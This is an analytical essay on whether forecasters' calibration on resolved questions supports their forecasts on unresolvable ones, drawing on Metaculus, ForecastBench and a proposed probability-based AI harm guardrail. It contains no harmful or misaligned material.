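# Does calibration on resolvable questions carry over to unresolvable ones?

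## Track records, calibration and the questions nobody can check

A probability forecast gives a numerical probability that the answer to a question is yes. People usually judge such forecasts by comparing them with what happened. Suppose that over several years a forecaster gave a probability of 70% to a thousand yes-or-no questions about politics and the economy, and seven hundred of them turned out yes. She now gives a 70% probability that fewer people will be alive in 2126 than in 2026. Nobody who has to act on that forecast this decade will see it checked. Her record is excellent, but it covers other questions, and whether it supports the new forecast depends on how those questions relate to the one about 2126.

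The *forecast*, f, is a number between 0 and 1. The *outcome*, Y, is the true answer, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The *features*, X, are what the forecaster knows about a question when making the forecast, such as its topic, the data available and its *horizon*, the time left until the answer is due. A question is *resolved* once somebody has established its answer, and *unresolved* if nobody has yet but somebody still may. It is *unresolvable* if the answer will never arrive or will arrive too late to be useful for checking. The population question is unresolvable for anyone making a decision today, although demographers should be able to answer it easily in 2126.

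An unresolvable question can still have an outcome that nobody learns. Calibration is a relation between forecasts and outcomes, so a forecaster may be well or badly calibrated on questions that no one will ever score.

### What a good record measures

A forecaster is *calibrated* if, for every probability p she uses, a share p of the questions to which she gave p have the answer yes. Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020), in *Distribution-free binary classification*, write this condition as E[Y | f(X) = a] = a for every value a that the forecast takes, and trace the idea to meteorologists assessing rain forecasts. It is also called marginal calibration, because it averages over all the questions that share a forecast. Conditional calibration is much stronger, since it requires the forecast to equal the true probability of yes for every value of the features. Gupta and colleagues say there is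 no basis for expecting a forecasting model to be conditionally calibrated without strong assumptions about how the data arise.

The common summary of a calibration record is the *expected calibration error*. One sorts the forecasts into groups of similar size of probability, takes the gap in each group between the average forecast and the share of yes answers, and averages the gaps with each group weighted by its number of questions:

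expected calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |share of yes in group b − average forecast in group b|

Here n_b is the number of questions in group b and N is the total. Suppose a forecaster answers 100 questions, giving 70% on 60 of them and 90% on the other 40. Of the 60, 42 resolve yes, which is exactly 70%. Of the 40, 32 resolve yes, which is 80%. The gaps are 0 and 0.10, so the error is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04. This figure is subject to sampling noise. Even if a forecaster's 70% is exactly right, the number of yes resolutions in 100 independent questions will often fall anywhere from about 61 to 79. To separate this problem from the one about 2126, the examples below assume records long enough to make the noise negligible.

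The *Brier score*, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, measures something broader. It is the average squared distance between forecast and outcome, so lower is better:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (fᵢ − yᵢ)²

A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the answer is yes and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it is no. If seven out of ten such forecasts resolve to yes, the average score is (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, and someone who predicts every outcome correctly with full certainty scores 0.

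The score has two parts. Write q(f) for the share of yes answers among questions that received forecast f. Then, on average,

Brier score = average of (f − q(f))² + average of q(f)(1 − q(f))

The term (f − q(f))² penalizes miscalibration and is zero for a calibrated forecaster. The remaining term, q(f)(1 − q(f)), is small only if the forecasts separate questions that mostly resolve yes from questions that mostly resolve no.

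A forecaster can be calibrated without being informative. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces 30% every morning has an expected calibration error of zero in the long run, but she doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. Gupta and colleagues prove more generally that a forecast is perfectly calibrated exactly when the questions can be grouped so that the forecast for each question equals the average outcome in its group. A perfectly calibrated forecast may use groups as fine as the features allow, in which case it is the true probability given everything known. It may also put all questions into one group, in which case it is the base rate, the overall share of yes answers.

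A good calibration record does not show how finely a forecaster distinguishes among questions. That gap is tolerable while the mix of questions she faces stays the same, but it becomes serious once the mix changes.

### Two sets of questions

The *source* is the set of questions on which somebody measured calibration, and the *target* is the set to which one wants to carry the result. Much of statistics assumes that the difference between them doesn't matter. In the basic setting that Gupta and colleagues study, the calibration data and the new case are independent draws from the same distribution, and their guarantees there hold under that condition. The guarantees are approximate, since even a base rate can only be estimated from a finite sample. The condition is plainly doubtful for the question about 2126, which nobody drew from the same distribution as questions about next year's inflation.

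The mildest difference between source and target is *covariate shift* ("covariate" is a statistician's word for a feature), in which the mix of features changes but the probability of the outcome given the features does not. For example, a forecaster who built her record mostly on three-month questions might now face mostly two-year questions, while questions at each horizon still come true as often as they did before.

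*Overlap* is the separate condition that every kind of question in the target also occurs with positive probability in the source. Overlap still holds if two-year questions are merely rare in the record. But if horizon is among the features that matter, a record with no hundred-year questions lacks overlap with the question about 2126. Checking whether a kind of question behaves the same way in both sets requires outcomes for that kind from both, so without overlap, covariate shift is an assumption that cannot be checked.

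An invented example shows how these conditions interact. A forecaster faces three kinds of question and can tell which kind each one is. Questions of kind A resolve yes 80% of the time, questions of kind B resolve yes 40% of the time, and questions of kind C never resolve. She gives a probability of 70% for every question.

| Kind | Share of resolved questions | Share with the answer yes | Forecast |
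|---|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 80% | 70% |
| B | 25% | 40% | 70% |
| C | none | unknown | 70% |

Among the resolved questions, the share of yes answers is 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.70, which matches her forecast of 70%. Her expected calibration error is therefore zero, even though her forecasts are ten percentage points too low on A and thirty too high on B. The errors cancel because A happens to be three times as common as B among the questions that resolve.

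The Brier score distinguishes her from a colleague who says 80% to A and 40% to B. Both are perfectly calibrated, but she scores 0.21 and the colleague scores better, at 0.75 × 0.16 + 0.25 × 0.24 = 0.18. A reader who sees only the 0.21 cannot tell whether she forecast carelessly or the questions were that hard to call, because 0.21 would also have been the best possible score if all the resolved questions had been of a single kind that comes true 70% of the time.

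Suppose the target questions are instead 25% A and 75% B, with the same share of yes answers within each kind as before. This is covariate shift with overlap intact, and the overall share of yes answers drops to 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.50. The same forecaster, forecasting as she did before, is now twenty points too high on average, while her colleague remains calibrated.

Kind C poses a different problem. Her 70% is badly wrong if 5% of these questions have the answer yes and exactly right if 70% do, but the resolved record is identical in both cases. A longer record would not help, because it would only contain more questions of kinds A and B. The colleague has the same problem. She has learned that the right forecast is 80% for A and 40% for B, but neither figure determines the right forecast for C. She may know something about C, such as what it has in common with A or what causes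 the outcomes, but then her forecast rests on that knowledge and on her judgement of the resemblance.

### A safeguard built on probabilities

Long-range forecasters have long faced this problem, and it now also arises in AI safety, where some researchers want to use one AI's probabilities to restrain other AIs. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a non-agentic system called Scientist AI, which answers questions but has no goals of its own to pursue. A world model generates theories that explain the observed data. An inference machine then combines the theories, weighting each by its simplicity and its fit to the data, to give a probability for any proposed answer to any question. If two theories fit equally well, and an action is harmless under one but certain to do harm under the other, the system should report a 50% probability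 of harm rather than pick one theory. As a "guardrail", it would estimate the probability that another AI's proposed action leads to harm, and block the action if the estimate crossed a threshold. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that proposes to deploy a software patch. Some damage from a patch shows within hours, but other damage may surface years later or never be traced to the patch. If the guardrail blocks the patch, no one finds out what it would have done.

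A small difference in the estimated probability of harm can change whether the system releases an answer. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal version, in which the system withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm, ln(p / (1 − p)), by at least a set amount compared with staying silent. Suppose that amount is 1 and the probability of harm under silence is 1%. If the estimate under release is 2%, the log-odds rise by about 0.70 and the system releases the answer. If the estimate is 3%, they rise by about 1.12 and the system withholds it. Telling 2% from 3% by counting outcomes would take roughly a thousand comparable cases in which the system released the answer.

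Bengio and colleagues count calibration as part of what they mean by an honest system, but they judge it against the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from the prior weights on theories and the data collected so far. They acknowledge that this posterior can itself be mistaken, and that their theorems do not settle whether the data are sufficient for it to identify the relevant hazards. They class statements about an agent's intentions or beliefs as unobservable, and say that one can generally do no better than infer a probability for them. They also require every future event to share its causal mechanism with some past event, so that forecasts draw on mechanisms that past data have already constrained. This assumption may well be reasonable for physics, but it is a strong one for the conduct of AI systems unlike any yet built, and the link between questions with known answers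 and the questions the guardrail would face depends heavily on it.

The forecaster with her 2126 question and the guardrail with its patch thus rely on an inference of the same form. On the source questions, a share p of those that received the forecast p had the answer yes. The same forecaster, working in the same way, gives p to a set of target questions. Therefore a share p of those target questions have the answer yes. In symbols, the step goes from

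P(Y = 1 | f = p, source) = p

to

P(Y = 1 | f = p, target) = p

where the target may consist wholly of questions that never resolve. Even if the step succeeds, it yields a claim about a set of questions, and a single question such as the one about 2126 inherits the 70% only as a member of some such set. As it stands the inference is invalid. In the invented example both premises hold for kind C, and the conclusion is true or false depending on a number that the record does not contain. It needs a further premise about how source and target are related, and the difficulty is to find one that is strong enough to license the step and that evidence from resolved questions could still support.

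## What makes a question unresolvable

Some open questions will be answered if we wait long enough, and others never will be. Two tests help tell them apart. The first is whether the question has a definite answer, even if nobody knows it. The second is whether a question with the same features could ever be scored as part of a track record.

The second test applies to kinds of question rather than single questions. Bengio and colleagues use rain in Montreal on January 1, 2030 as an example of a statement that is true or false, although nobody yet knows which. Someone who must make a decision in 2027 cannot wait for the answer. But a weather service could already hold decades of scored forecasts for New Year's Day in Montreal, all made several years ahead, and those would be good evidence about this one. One missing answer matters little if the record contains many similar questions.

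The degrees of unresolvability below run roughly from the easiest to repair to the hardest.

| Degree | Example | Definite answer? | Could its kind enter a track record? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet due | Will it rain in Montreal on January 1, 2030? | Yes | Yes, after a wait |
| Due too late to help | Will fewer people be alive in 2126 than in 2026? | Yes | Yes, but long after the decision |
| Costly or secret | Does a certain country hold an undeclared stock of nerve agent? | Yes | Yes, if someone pays for inspections or opens the files |
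| Too vague to judge | Will the United States collapse by 2050? | Not until someone defines "collapse" | Only in a reworded form |
| About an action not taken | Would the blocked software patch have caused an outage? | Disputed | Sometimes, through experiments |
| About a hidden cause | Did the author of a false statement believe it? | Usually | Rarely, and on indirect evidence |
| Without an agreed fact | Is it wrong to lie to spare someone's feelings? | Disputed | No |

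Only the Montreal question is merely unresolved, and only for someone who plans to review the forecaster in 2031. For the person who has to decide in 2027, it is unresolvable.

### What time and money can recover

The population question will join the record of resolved questions once enough time has passed, provided that somebody archives the forecast. A demographer in 2130 could then use the result to judge the next century-long forecast.

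Paying for checks is faster, and nobody has to check every case. Suppose a company has installed 10,000 software patches, a forecaster gave each a 3% probability of having introduced a new security weakness, and searching all of them thoroughly would cost too much. The company pays auditors to search 200 patches picked at random. If they find a weakness in 6, or 3%, the result also supports the forecasts for the other 9,800, because the sample was random. The true share of patches that introduced a weakness is probably between about 1% and 6%, assuming that the auditors overlook nothing. Forecasts about secret data could be checked in the same way if the holder released a random sample. But governments usually choose which files to release, and then the open files may be poor evidence about the closed ones.

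Vague questions need to be reworded before they can resolve. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a poor question, and suggests asking instead for the country's score in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050. That question should resolve, but it isn't what a person worried about collapse wanted to know, since a country could in principle lose half its territory and keep its score. Rewording changes what is being forecast, so how far a record on the new question supports forecasts on the old one depends on how closely their answers are related. Nobody can measure that relationship without first deciding what would count as an answer to the old question.

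### Questions with no outcome

A forecaster can be calibrated on questions whose outcomes nobody learns, but not on questions that have no outcome. Without an outcome Y, the left-hand side of the calibration condition E[Y | f(X) = a] = a is undefined, so she is neither calibrated nor miscalibrated.

Metaculus has two labels for questions that it cannot score, and they roughly match this distinction. It resolves a question as Ambiguous when the state of the world is unclear, for instance because media reports conflict or an expected data source has disappeared. It annuls a question when the state of the world is clear but the question isn't, often because the wording didn't cover what happened. Forecasters receive no score in either case. An Ambiguous question usually has an outcome that nobody could establish, so leaving it out loses information, and a forecaster's measured calibration may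 differ from her calibration on all the questions. Leaving out an annulled question loses no such information if its wording doesn't determine an answer.

Moral questions are harder to classify, because they may have true answers even if people don't agree on them. Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true. If they are right, a forecaster who gives those claims probabilities is well or badly calibrated, though no record could show which. Non-cognitivists hold that moral sentences cannot be true or false, so on their view calibration does not apply. Bengio and colleagues try not to take sides. Their system would store the sentence "torture is wrong" as a record that a named person said it, which is true or false on any view of morality. They limit their case for accuracy to claims with a determinate truth value, and do not guarantee that the system would converge to the moral truth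 even if there is one.

### Hard cases

Metaculus lets users forecast an event twice, once assuming that a second event happens and once assuming that it doesn't. When it becomes clear whether the second event happened, the platform annuls the forecast whose assumption was false. Whether the annulled question still has a definite answer is open to dispute. It does in the causal models that Bengio and colleagues use, where every variable is a fixed function of its causes and some random noise, so one can hold the noise constant, change the action and calculate what would have happened. If the world is irreducibly random, the answer may be only a probability.

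A randomised trial can supply some of the missing outcomes. Suppose 60% of patients on a drug recover in a trial large enough for noise not to matter. Before the trial, a forecaster gives a 60% probability that a particular patient, who will get the placebo, would recover on the drug. Nobody will ever see that patient on the drug. But because chance decided who got it, the patients who did are similar as a group to those who got the placebo, and their outcomes can check such forecasts for the placebo group as a whole.

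Now suppose that the patient took the placebo and did not recover, and we ask whether she would have recovered on the drug. Her failure to recover on the placebo is now one of her features, and nobody in the record has both that feature and a known outcome on the drug. The trial is compatible with any probability from 27% to 100%. If everyone who recovered on the placebo would also have recovered on the drug, the drug would have cured only 15 of every 55 patients who did not recover on the placebo. At the other extreme, it would have cured all 55 but prevented recovery in 40 of the 45 who recovered without it. So the trial makes the first question about this patient checkable, but not the second.

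An operator could apply the same method to an AI guardrail by letting through a random sample of the patches it would otherwise block. That may be acceptable if the worst result is a brief outage, but it is not acceptable for the actions people most want a guardrail to stop.

**A panel of judges** can settle a vague question. For exceptionally important questions, Metaculus names a Resolution Council in the resolution criteria, made up of one or more people with authority to decide the answer. If such a council is due to rule in 2050 on whether the United States has collapsed, "Will the council rule yes?" has a definite answer and can count toward a forecaster's track record. A forecaster might be very well calibrated on questions like this, but that calibration would be about how councils rule. The difference between predicting the ruling and predicting collapse doesn't matter if the federal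 government has dissolved and foreign troops occupy Washington, because any council will rule yes. But if half the states openly ignore federal law, two councils might well rule differently, and then the ruling creates the answer. Giving the same cases to several independent councils would show how often this happens. A panel of ethicists could also rule on a moral question, but agreement among them would show only that the ruling is predictable. A non-cognitivist would accept that without conceding that the moral question had a correct answer.

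**A nuclear war question due in 2097**, such as whether a nuclear war will kill at least a million people before that year, passes the first test because it has a definite answer, apart from borderline cases about what counts as a war. It fails the second test for anyone considering it today, because a yes could be confirmed tomorrow but a no cannot be confirmed before 2097. After a large enough war, there might also be nobody left to record the yes. A question about the next five years would resolve in time, but whether it still counts as the same kind of question is the point in dispute. Longer horizons also add some vagueness. Metaculus warns that good questions become harder to write the further ahead they look, since the criteria have to cover every outcome that could occur.

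### Questions for an AI world model

Scientist AI is meant to answer questions of nearly every degree of resolvability. One of its designers' examples is the result of a football match, which anyone can check the same evening. *AI Safety* says the system might estimate whether the software patch will repair the vulnerability, interrupt an essential service or introduce another weakness. Engineers can soon check the first two, but failing to find a new weakness does not prove that there is none.

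Some of the proposed questions are counterfactual by design. A published election forecast can influence the election, so Bengio and colleagues suggest asking for the probability of a result assuming that the system's output has no effect on the world, for example because someone deletes it at once. If the operators then publish the forecast, the assumption is false and the question is about an election that never took place. The operators could still build a track record on such questions by sealing a random selection of forecasts until the results are in. Withholding forecasts would do little harm for elections, but much more when somebody urgently needs the forecast.

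An impossible assumption causes a different problem. The probability of Y given X is

P(Y | X) = P(Y and X) / P(X)

and if P(X) is zero, this is zero divided by zero. Any number the system gives then satisfies its training objective equally well. Here it is the forecast that lacks a definition, whatever one thinks about the outcome. Bengio and colleagues would have the guardrail reject such queries, and also those whose premise is merely very improbable, especially if harm could result.

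Other questions concern hidden causes. If the sentence "AI will never surpass humans" appears in the training data, the data shows that someone wrote it, but not whether it is true. The design therefore treats the sentence's truth as one possible hidden cause of someone writing it, alongside others such as the author's intentions. Some claims can still be checked even though their truth is hidden from the data. A physicist can test a flat-earther's claim that the Earth accelerates upward at 9.8 metres per second squared. "AI will never surpass humans" could be proven false someday, but it can never be confirmed, because AI might always surpass humans later. The author's intentions are even harder to check, since even a confession is only evidence about them.

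The theory in the 2026 paper is weaker for such cases. For observable statements, Bengio and colleagues state a formal proposition that the system's probabilities approach the Bayesian posterior as computation grows. For unobservable ones, they claim informally that the system can correctly judge whether the posterior lies inside a given interval. Neither result compares a probability with what somebody intended. They also assume that a system that has learned to treat truth as an explanation for what people assert will keep doing so in fields where it has seen no confirmed facts. They describe this as an empirical premise that needs validation. Validating it directly would require confirmed facts from those fields, and there may be few confirmed facts about intentions.

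The guardrail also has to interpret instructions such as "do no harm". Suppose an action has a 1% probability of causing physical injury and a 30% probability of causing either injury or serious financial loss. The probability of harm is 1% if "harm" means only injury, and 30% if it includes financial loss. A system that averages the two readings equally reports 15.5%. If it instead gives the injury-only reading 90% of the weight, it reports 3.9%, which could easily fall on the other side of a threshold. We can check the 1% and the 30% against records of injuries and losses, but we can't check the weights unless the person who wrote the instruction had one reading in mind and is available to say so. Bengio and colleagues also describe a stricter rule, which blocks an action if it is likely enough to violate at least one plausible reading. This makes the exact weights less important, but someone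 still has to decide which readings are plausible.

### Unpredictable questions

Unpredictability is different from unresolvability. Coin tosses are unpredictable, but they resolve within seconds, and a forecaster who always says 50% will be well calibrated on them. It is almost certain that the sun will rise over Montreal on January 1, 2126, but nobody making a decision today will see that prediction checked.

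In *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, Aggarwal (2026) gave each of twelve language models 40 cases that asked whether a stock would close higher ten trading days later. The cases had equal numbers of rises and falls, and all dates were after the models' training data ended. A model could give a probability, call a web search that had no access to the future, or decline because the outcome was unpredictable. The models answered 6.5% of the time when they saw only the question, and 54.0% of the time when they also saw a professional-looking display of technical indicators. Their answers with the display had a Brier score of 0.281, worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%.

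Aggarwal then added a short triage instruction telling the models to classify the question as knowable or not before acting. This cut the share of answers from 54.0% to 10.2%, while an instruction of the same length to be thorough and diligent cut it only to 47.6%. Under the triage instruction, the models classified the question as irreducibly uncertain 90% of the time, and when they did, they almost never answered. They could evidently recognise this type of question when asked to, but often failed to act on that distinction unprompted. A similar instruction might help with unresolvable questions, but the study did not test this, since all its stock questions resolved within weeks.

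The study is a preprint by a single author, and the models differed widely. On further questions about cryptocurrency, sport and weather, with indicators shown, two models always answered and one never did. The headline figures also count any probability as a commitment, even exactly 50%. If only probabilities at least 15 points from 50% are counted, the share of answers before the triage instruction was 7.5% rather than 54.0%. The share fell by 44 points after the instruction, so at least 36 of those points must have come from answers close to 50%, which is roughly the right forecast for an unpredictable stock price.

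## How resolved questions differ from the rest

In the invented example, we assumed that the forecaster's record had no questions of kind C. Real track records also lack whole kinds of question, usually for reasons unrelated to forecasting skill. For a question to enter a track record, someone has to write it, other people have to want to forecast it, and a source has to exist that settles it. The questions that drop out at each step are not a random sample.

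### From draft to record

Most draft questions can be discarded before any forecaster sees them. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models drafted 14,073 questions from news articles and company revenue forecasts. Other models then graded the drafts, and the system kept only those rated "great" for both quality and lack of ambiguity, and "very certainly yes" for whether an AI agent could resolve them. After duplicates were removed, 1,499 questions remained, or about 11%.

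Annulment after publication removes far fewer questions. An expert who checked 100 of the surviving questions judged that 3 deserved annulment, all because a data source was unavailable. In one case, a US government shutdown had halted data collection. Bosse and colleagues estimate an annulment rate of about 4%, compared with roughly 8% historically on Metaculus, but the sample is small enough that the two rates may not differ. There is no record of the questions that nobody published, so they can't be counted the way annulled ones can.

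The same team treats clear and timely resolution as primary goals for its questions, and relevance to decisions as a secondary one. That order is sensible for a benchmark, since a question that resolves in 2050 can't be used to compare models now. Human forecasters who want to learn from their mistakes prefer questions that resolve soon for the same reason.

Prediction markets also give traders little financial reason to correct the price of a distant question, unless the platform pays interest on stakes. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the answer is yes and sells for 60 cents, and a trader is convinced that the right probability is 70%. She expects to gain 10 cents on 60, or about 17%. That is an excellent return over a month, but over ten years it comes to 1.6% a year, and she may do better with a savings account. The resulting thin trading can also keep the question out of benchmarks. *ForecastBench*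 (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which puts the same questions to language models and people, selected actively traded market questions because these tend to be of higher quality.

Resolved questions may also cover different topics from the rest. *Mantic Monday*, Astral Codex Ten's newsletter column on prediction markets, asks whether the kidnapping of Venezuela's president will weaken international law in a way that causes trouble later. It observes that questions like this are often long-range, conditional or hard to resolve, while the markets offer sports bets. This is a commentator's impression, not a measurement, but the incentives described above would produce the same pattern.

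### Old forecasts

Researchers could avoid waiting for long-range forecasts to resolve by scoring ones that people made decades ago. Luke Muehlhauser tried this for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that wanted to know how far to rely on forecasts of ten years or more. He found it difficult to learn much of value from the old forecasts.

Some of the old forecasts are precise enough to check against measurements, such as one from 1972 that put the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air at 380 parts per million by 2000. Others are too vague to check. A 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 doesn't specify how accurate a reliable forecast has to be. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast said that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and older by 2000. Researchers whom Open Philanthropy commissioned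 to check it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and older.

A worse problem for calibration is that the forecasters seldom gave probabilities, and words like "likely" are too imprecise to replace them. Muehlhauser adds that the people who ran or funded even the most prominent long-range exercises he had seen apparently never checked the forecasts.

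He also draws a comparison with Open Philanthropy's own forecasts. Staff stated most of these imprecisely because the factors that mattered most to a grant were impossible or too expensive to specify. Requiring clear resolution criteria in those cases would exclude the factors the forecaster was supposed to assess.

### Horizon and data

The filters strongly favour questions with short horizons. Muehlhauser notes that most forecasts in the Good Judgment Project, a large tournament study co-led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, had horizons of one to six months. In an earlier study, Tetlock asked experts about events up to 25 years away, but only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due when he published the results in 2005. The pattern continued in early 2026, when Metaculus ran a tournament for AI forecasters in which all 297 scored questions resolved between January and May.

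Grilo (2023), in *Exploring Metaculus’ community predictions*, collected 5,335 Metaculus questions, of which 2,337 had resolved. Across all of them, the average time from publication to actual or scheduled resolution was 27.6 years, although a few very distant questions probably pull that figure up. The yes-or-no questions that could be scored on early forecasts look quite different:

| Time before resolution | Questions with a scorable forecast |
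|---|---|
| At resolution | 1,710 |
| 6 months | 777 |
| 1 year | 334 |
| 3 years | 57 |
| 5 years | 8 |

Metaculus was then only about seven years old, which partly explains this. Still, anyone using the record to judge a five-year forecast had only eight questions to rely on.

Forecasters may also learn a habit from short-window questions that doesn't transfer to longer ones. Bosse and colleagues found that when a large institution announces a plan, questions about whether it will happen within three months almost always resolve no, because such institutions are slow. Over ten years, many of the same plans might go through. In their set, 29% of questions resolved yes, compared with 33% in the 2026 tournament, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results*. But the share of yes answers doesn't necessarily rise with the horizon. Grilo found a weak tendency for it to fall among Metaculus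 questions.

Questions with plenty of data also have an advantage, because a regularly updated database can both inform the forecast and settle the answer. ForecastBench generates "dataset questions" from such databases, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by 10%. Its original question bank held 4,375 dataset questions and 2,060 questions from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. A single database of armed conflict and protest supplied 3,220 of the dataset questions.

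The benchmark now draws 250 market questions and 250 dataset questions every round, but the two types don't resolve at the same pace. In July 2024, *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, answered 90 market questions. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public data, reports that 57 of those questions had resolved by August 2026. The superforecasters' score also covered 521 dataset results, because each dataset question counts once for every date on which it comes due. The leaderboard gives the two types equal weight, which corrects the imbalance between them but still leaves out the 33 market questions that remain open. Those 33 are not a random sample of the 90, because when a question resolves can depend on what happens.

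ForecastBench includes dataset forecasts up to ten years ahead, but its first published results stopped at 180 days, and the three-year forecasts from July 2024 will not resolve until July 2027. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, from April 2026, says that the resolved questions lean toward the shortest horizons and toward dataset questions. The company sells human forecasts and has an interest in saying so, but the benchmark's schedule supports the claim about horizons.

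The number of resolved questions can also overstate how much evidence there is. In one ForecastBench sample, *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) counted 400 question-date pairs but only 355 distinct questions, and answers to the same question on different dates are likely to be related.

### Topic

Benchmarks built from the news reflect the topics that the news covers. Regulation and policy make up 22.5% of the question set that Bosse and colleagues generated, and diplomacy over the Gaza war makes up another 8.1%. They acknowledge that their method favours current affairs over science and technology. A later set of 1,417 questions from FutureSearch, the company where they work, is also mainly about geopolitics, regulation and economics.

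Topics also differ in how often their questions resolve. In Grilo's data, 25% of questions in the artificial intelligence category had resolved (50 of 199), compared with 44% of all questions. AI questions therefore made up 2.1% of the resolved questions but 5.0% of the rest.

This matters because forecasters do better on some topics than others. In his summary, Grilo reports that the Metaculus community's mean Brier score ranged from 0.0369 to 0.450 between the 5th and 95th percentiles of categories. His table gives 0.0367 and 0.300, so the wider range needs caution. Even the narrower range runs from a nearly perfect score to one worse than always saying 50% would earn. Some of this spread must be due to chance, because many categories contain only a handful of resolved questions.

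When Grilo consulted Metaculus's public track record page, forecasts in the AI category scored 0.237, which he described as close to random, compared with 0.126 for all questions (lower is better). Metaculus objected that the category covered only a small part of its AI questions, and published its own study pooling four categories. On 64 resolved yes-or-no questions, the community forecast scored 0.207 and the platform's weighted forecast, which gives more influence to people with better records, scored 0.182. On another 88 questions with numerical answers, the community's error was 0.096 on a comparable scale, compared with 0.172 for an uninformed forecast.

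Metaculus assessed its own forecasts, but its figures do show that the ones about AI were informative. It is less clear whether they are evidence that a forecast about, say, the arrival of general AI is reliable, because the pooled categories include funding for AI companies, export bans and the popularity of research fields. Metaculus warns that a good record across such questions doesn't guarantee accuracy on any specific one, and says that which comparison group to use is an open question.

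Language models also do better on some topics than on others. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, started with about 10,000 market questions, filtered them to 392 and tested four models on 150, with 25 in each of six categories. GPT-5 gave the right yes-or-no answer to 21 of the 25 geopolitics questions but only 13 of the 25 on sport, and the other three models also did better on geopolitics. The study's Brier scores are harder to trust. GPT-4.1 is reported to have answered 88% of the geopolitics questions correctly with a Brier score of 0.40. If its probabilities had agreed with its answers, each right answer would have scored at most 0.25 and each wrong one at most 1, so the average could not have exceeded 0.88 × 0.25 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.34. Perhaps confidence in a "no" was sometimes scored as a probability of yes.

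### Difficulty

It is less clear whether the filters select easier or harder questions. Plentiful data makes forecasting easier, and Muehlhauser points out that forecasters of sport or weather may have better Brier scores than forecasters of rare disasters because their subject is easier. But question writers also try to avoid trivial questions, and some long-range questions are about stable trends, which may be easier to forecast than the majority party two elections from now.

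In Dominus's data, the average squared error of the market price on ForecastBench's resolved questions rose by 37% over about four months of 2026, as more questions resolved. This may be because easier questions resolve earlier. However, ForecastBench also added new rounds of questions during that period, so a change in the kinds of questions could also explain the rise.

To compare difficulty properly, write π for the true probability of yes given everything known when the forecast was made. The two-part split of the Brier score then applies to a single question, and a forecast f has an expected score of

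(f − π)² + π(1 − π)

The second term is the difficulty of the question, the error that remains even if the forecast is perfect. At π = 0.5 it is 0.25, and at π = 0.05 it is about 0.05. Metaculus used this to defend its record on AI questions. Even a perfect forecaster scores worse than 0.207 on questions with a true probability between about 30% and 70%, and when Metaculus simulated outcomes as if the community's forecasts had been exactly right, the score was worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. Nobody observes π directly. Groups of resolved questions at least show how often the answer was yes, but questions with no outcomes require a proxy.

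**Forecast entropy** measures how uncertain the forecast itself is:

H = −f ln f − (1 − f) ln(1 − f)

The entropy of a forecast is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. The simpler quantity f(1 − f), where f is the forecast probability, follows the same pattern and equals the Brier score the forecaster should expect if her probability is right. Its weakness is that it assumes the calibration one hoped to establish. If she gives 2% to events that happen 20% of the time, she expects a score of about 0.02 but averages about 0.19. She would have averaged 0.16 even with the correct forecast of 20%. Entropy also mixes what Bosse and colleagues call research difficulty, the work of obtaining better information, with judgement difficulty, the work of drawing the right conclusion from it. A forecaster may say 50% because nobody can know, or because she hasn't looked up a published figure.

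**Disagreement** among forecasters can measure a question's difficulty without relying on any one person's confidence, but it fails on a coin toss, where everyone says 50% and the question is as hard as a yes-or-no question can be. Forecasters may also agree because they share a source. ForecastBench shows its participants a recent market price, and Dominus found that 77 of 531 sets of forecasts had a correlation above 0.95 with the market. Agreement among those sets is weak evidence that a question is easy, though the correlation doesn't prove copying. Grilo tested a related measure, how much the community revised its forecast during the second half of the time a question was open. Larger revisions went with worse scores, but the correlation was 0.26, so revisions account for only about 7% of the variation in scores.

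A simple baseline, such as extending the past trend or polling educated people, gives a more objective standard of difficulty. ForecastBench uses the market price as its baseline and subtracts the market's squared error from the forecaster's. If the price was 30%, the forecast 40% and the answer yes, the adjusted score is 0.36 − 0.49 = −0.13, so the forecaster beat the market. But this score can only be calculated once the answer is known. Without the answer, one can still test the baseline on earlier months for a question about protests in Niger, but not for one about an unprecedented event. Questions that are hard for the baseline may also be less hard for other forecasters. Dominus estimates that the average forecaster's squared error rises only about two-thirds as much as the market's.

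The original ForecastBench rules scored open market questions against the crowd's latest forecast, c, as a temporary substitute for the outcome. Karger and colleagues justified this on the grounds that crowd forecasts tend toward the truth as the resolution date approaches, but that is little help when the date is decades away. Even if the crowd is exactly right, so that c = π, the substitute score is (f − c)², which leaves out the difficulty term c(1 − c). If the crowd is right and stays at 60%, a forecaster who says 70% scores 0.01 while the question is open, but her expected score once it resolves is 0.25. A forecaster who copies the crowd scores a perfect 0 until the crowd's forecast moves, however wrong the crowd is.

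## When the answer decides whether a question resolves

Topic, horizon and available data all affect which questions enter a track record, and an analyst could write them down as features. For many questions, the answer also affects whether they have entered the record by a given date. "Will a fusion plant supply power to a public grid before October 2036?" can resolve yes on any day before the deadline but can resolve no only at the deadline, so until then it can enter the record only as a yes.

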